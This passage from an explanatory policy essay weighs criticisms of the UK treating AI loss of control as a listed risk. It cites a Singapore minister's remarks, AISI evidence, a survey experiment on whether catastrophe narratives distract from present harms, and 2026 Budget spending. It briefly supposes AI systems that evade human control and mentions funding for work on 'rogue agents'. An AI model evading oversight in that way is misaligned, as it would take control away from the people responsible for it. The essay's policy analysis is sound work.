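The other criticism is that the label makes a risk of unknown likelihood seem unlikely. British officials came close to doing this before the Bletchley summit in 2023, when they called an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely" but admitted that they lacked the evidence to rule it out, according to City AM's *No10*.

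At the summit itself, Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, drew a more active conclusion from the same lack of evidence. Summarising one of the discussions, she said it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control, but because nobody could rule the danger out, it might be suitable to take "more substantive action in the near term", perhaps even pausing some development. *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats* (McElroy, 2023) reproduces her remarks.

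Defenders of the label have a good answer to Teo, which is that ignorance is a poor reason to spend money without some positive sign of danger. There were few such signs in 2023. By November 2026, AISI could point to companies using AI to build their next models and to safety techniques with known limitations, and Burnham could add a series of break-ins. These signs don't give a probability for loss of control, but they distinguish it from the many other things that nobody can rule out.

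### Whether extreme scenarios crowd out present harms

Another objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. If the objection is right, listing loss of control in a prominent register would take attention from those harms even if the entry were accurate.

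Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans beforehand. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits, then asked how much various AI risks worried them.

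Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In every group, people worried considerably more about these immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever is in the news. It is weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has had years of coverage. More importantly, a survey respondent can worry about every risk, but a minister with £100 million and limited time has to choose between them. Attention to one risk could therefore crowd out others in government budgets and schedules, even if it doesn't make people worry less about them.

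British spending gives mixed evidence on whether concern about loss of control diverts money from other risks. The 2026 Budget allocated £40 million for work on rogue agents and £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs and living standards. The largest sums went to biosecurity and cyber defence. This Budget shows no visible diversion, though nobody can tell what the Treasury would have spent without the concern about loss of control.

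When ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute later called this a "clearer, more focused remit". Bias in AI systems, a present harm, thus lost the attention of a well-funded public body. Fear of loss of control was probably a small part of the reason, since the new remit favoured work on hackers and terrorists as much as work on loss of control. Discrimination law still applied to companies that used biased systems.
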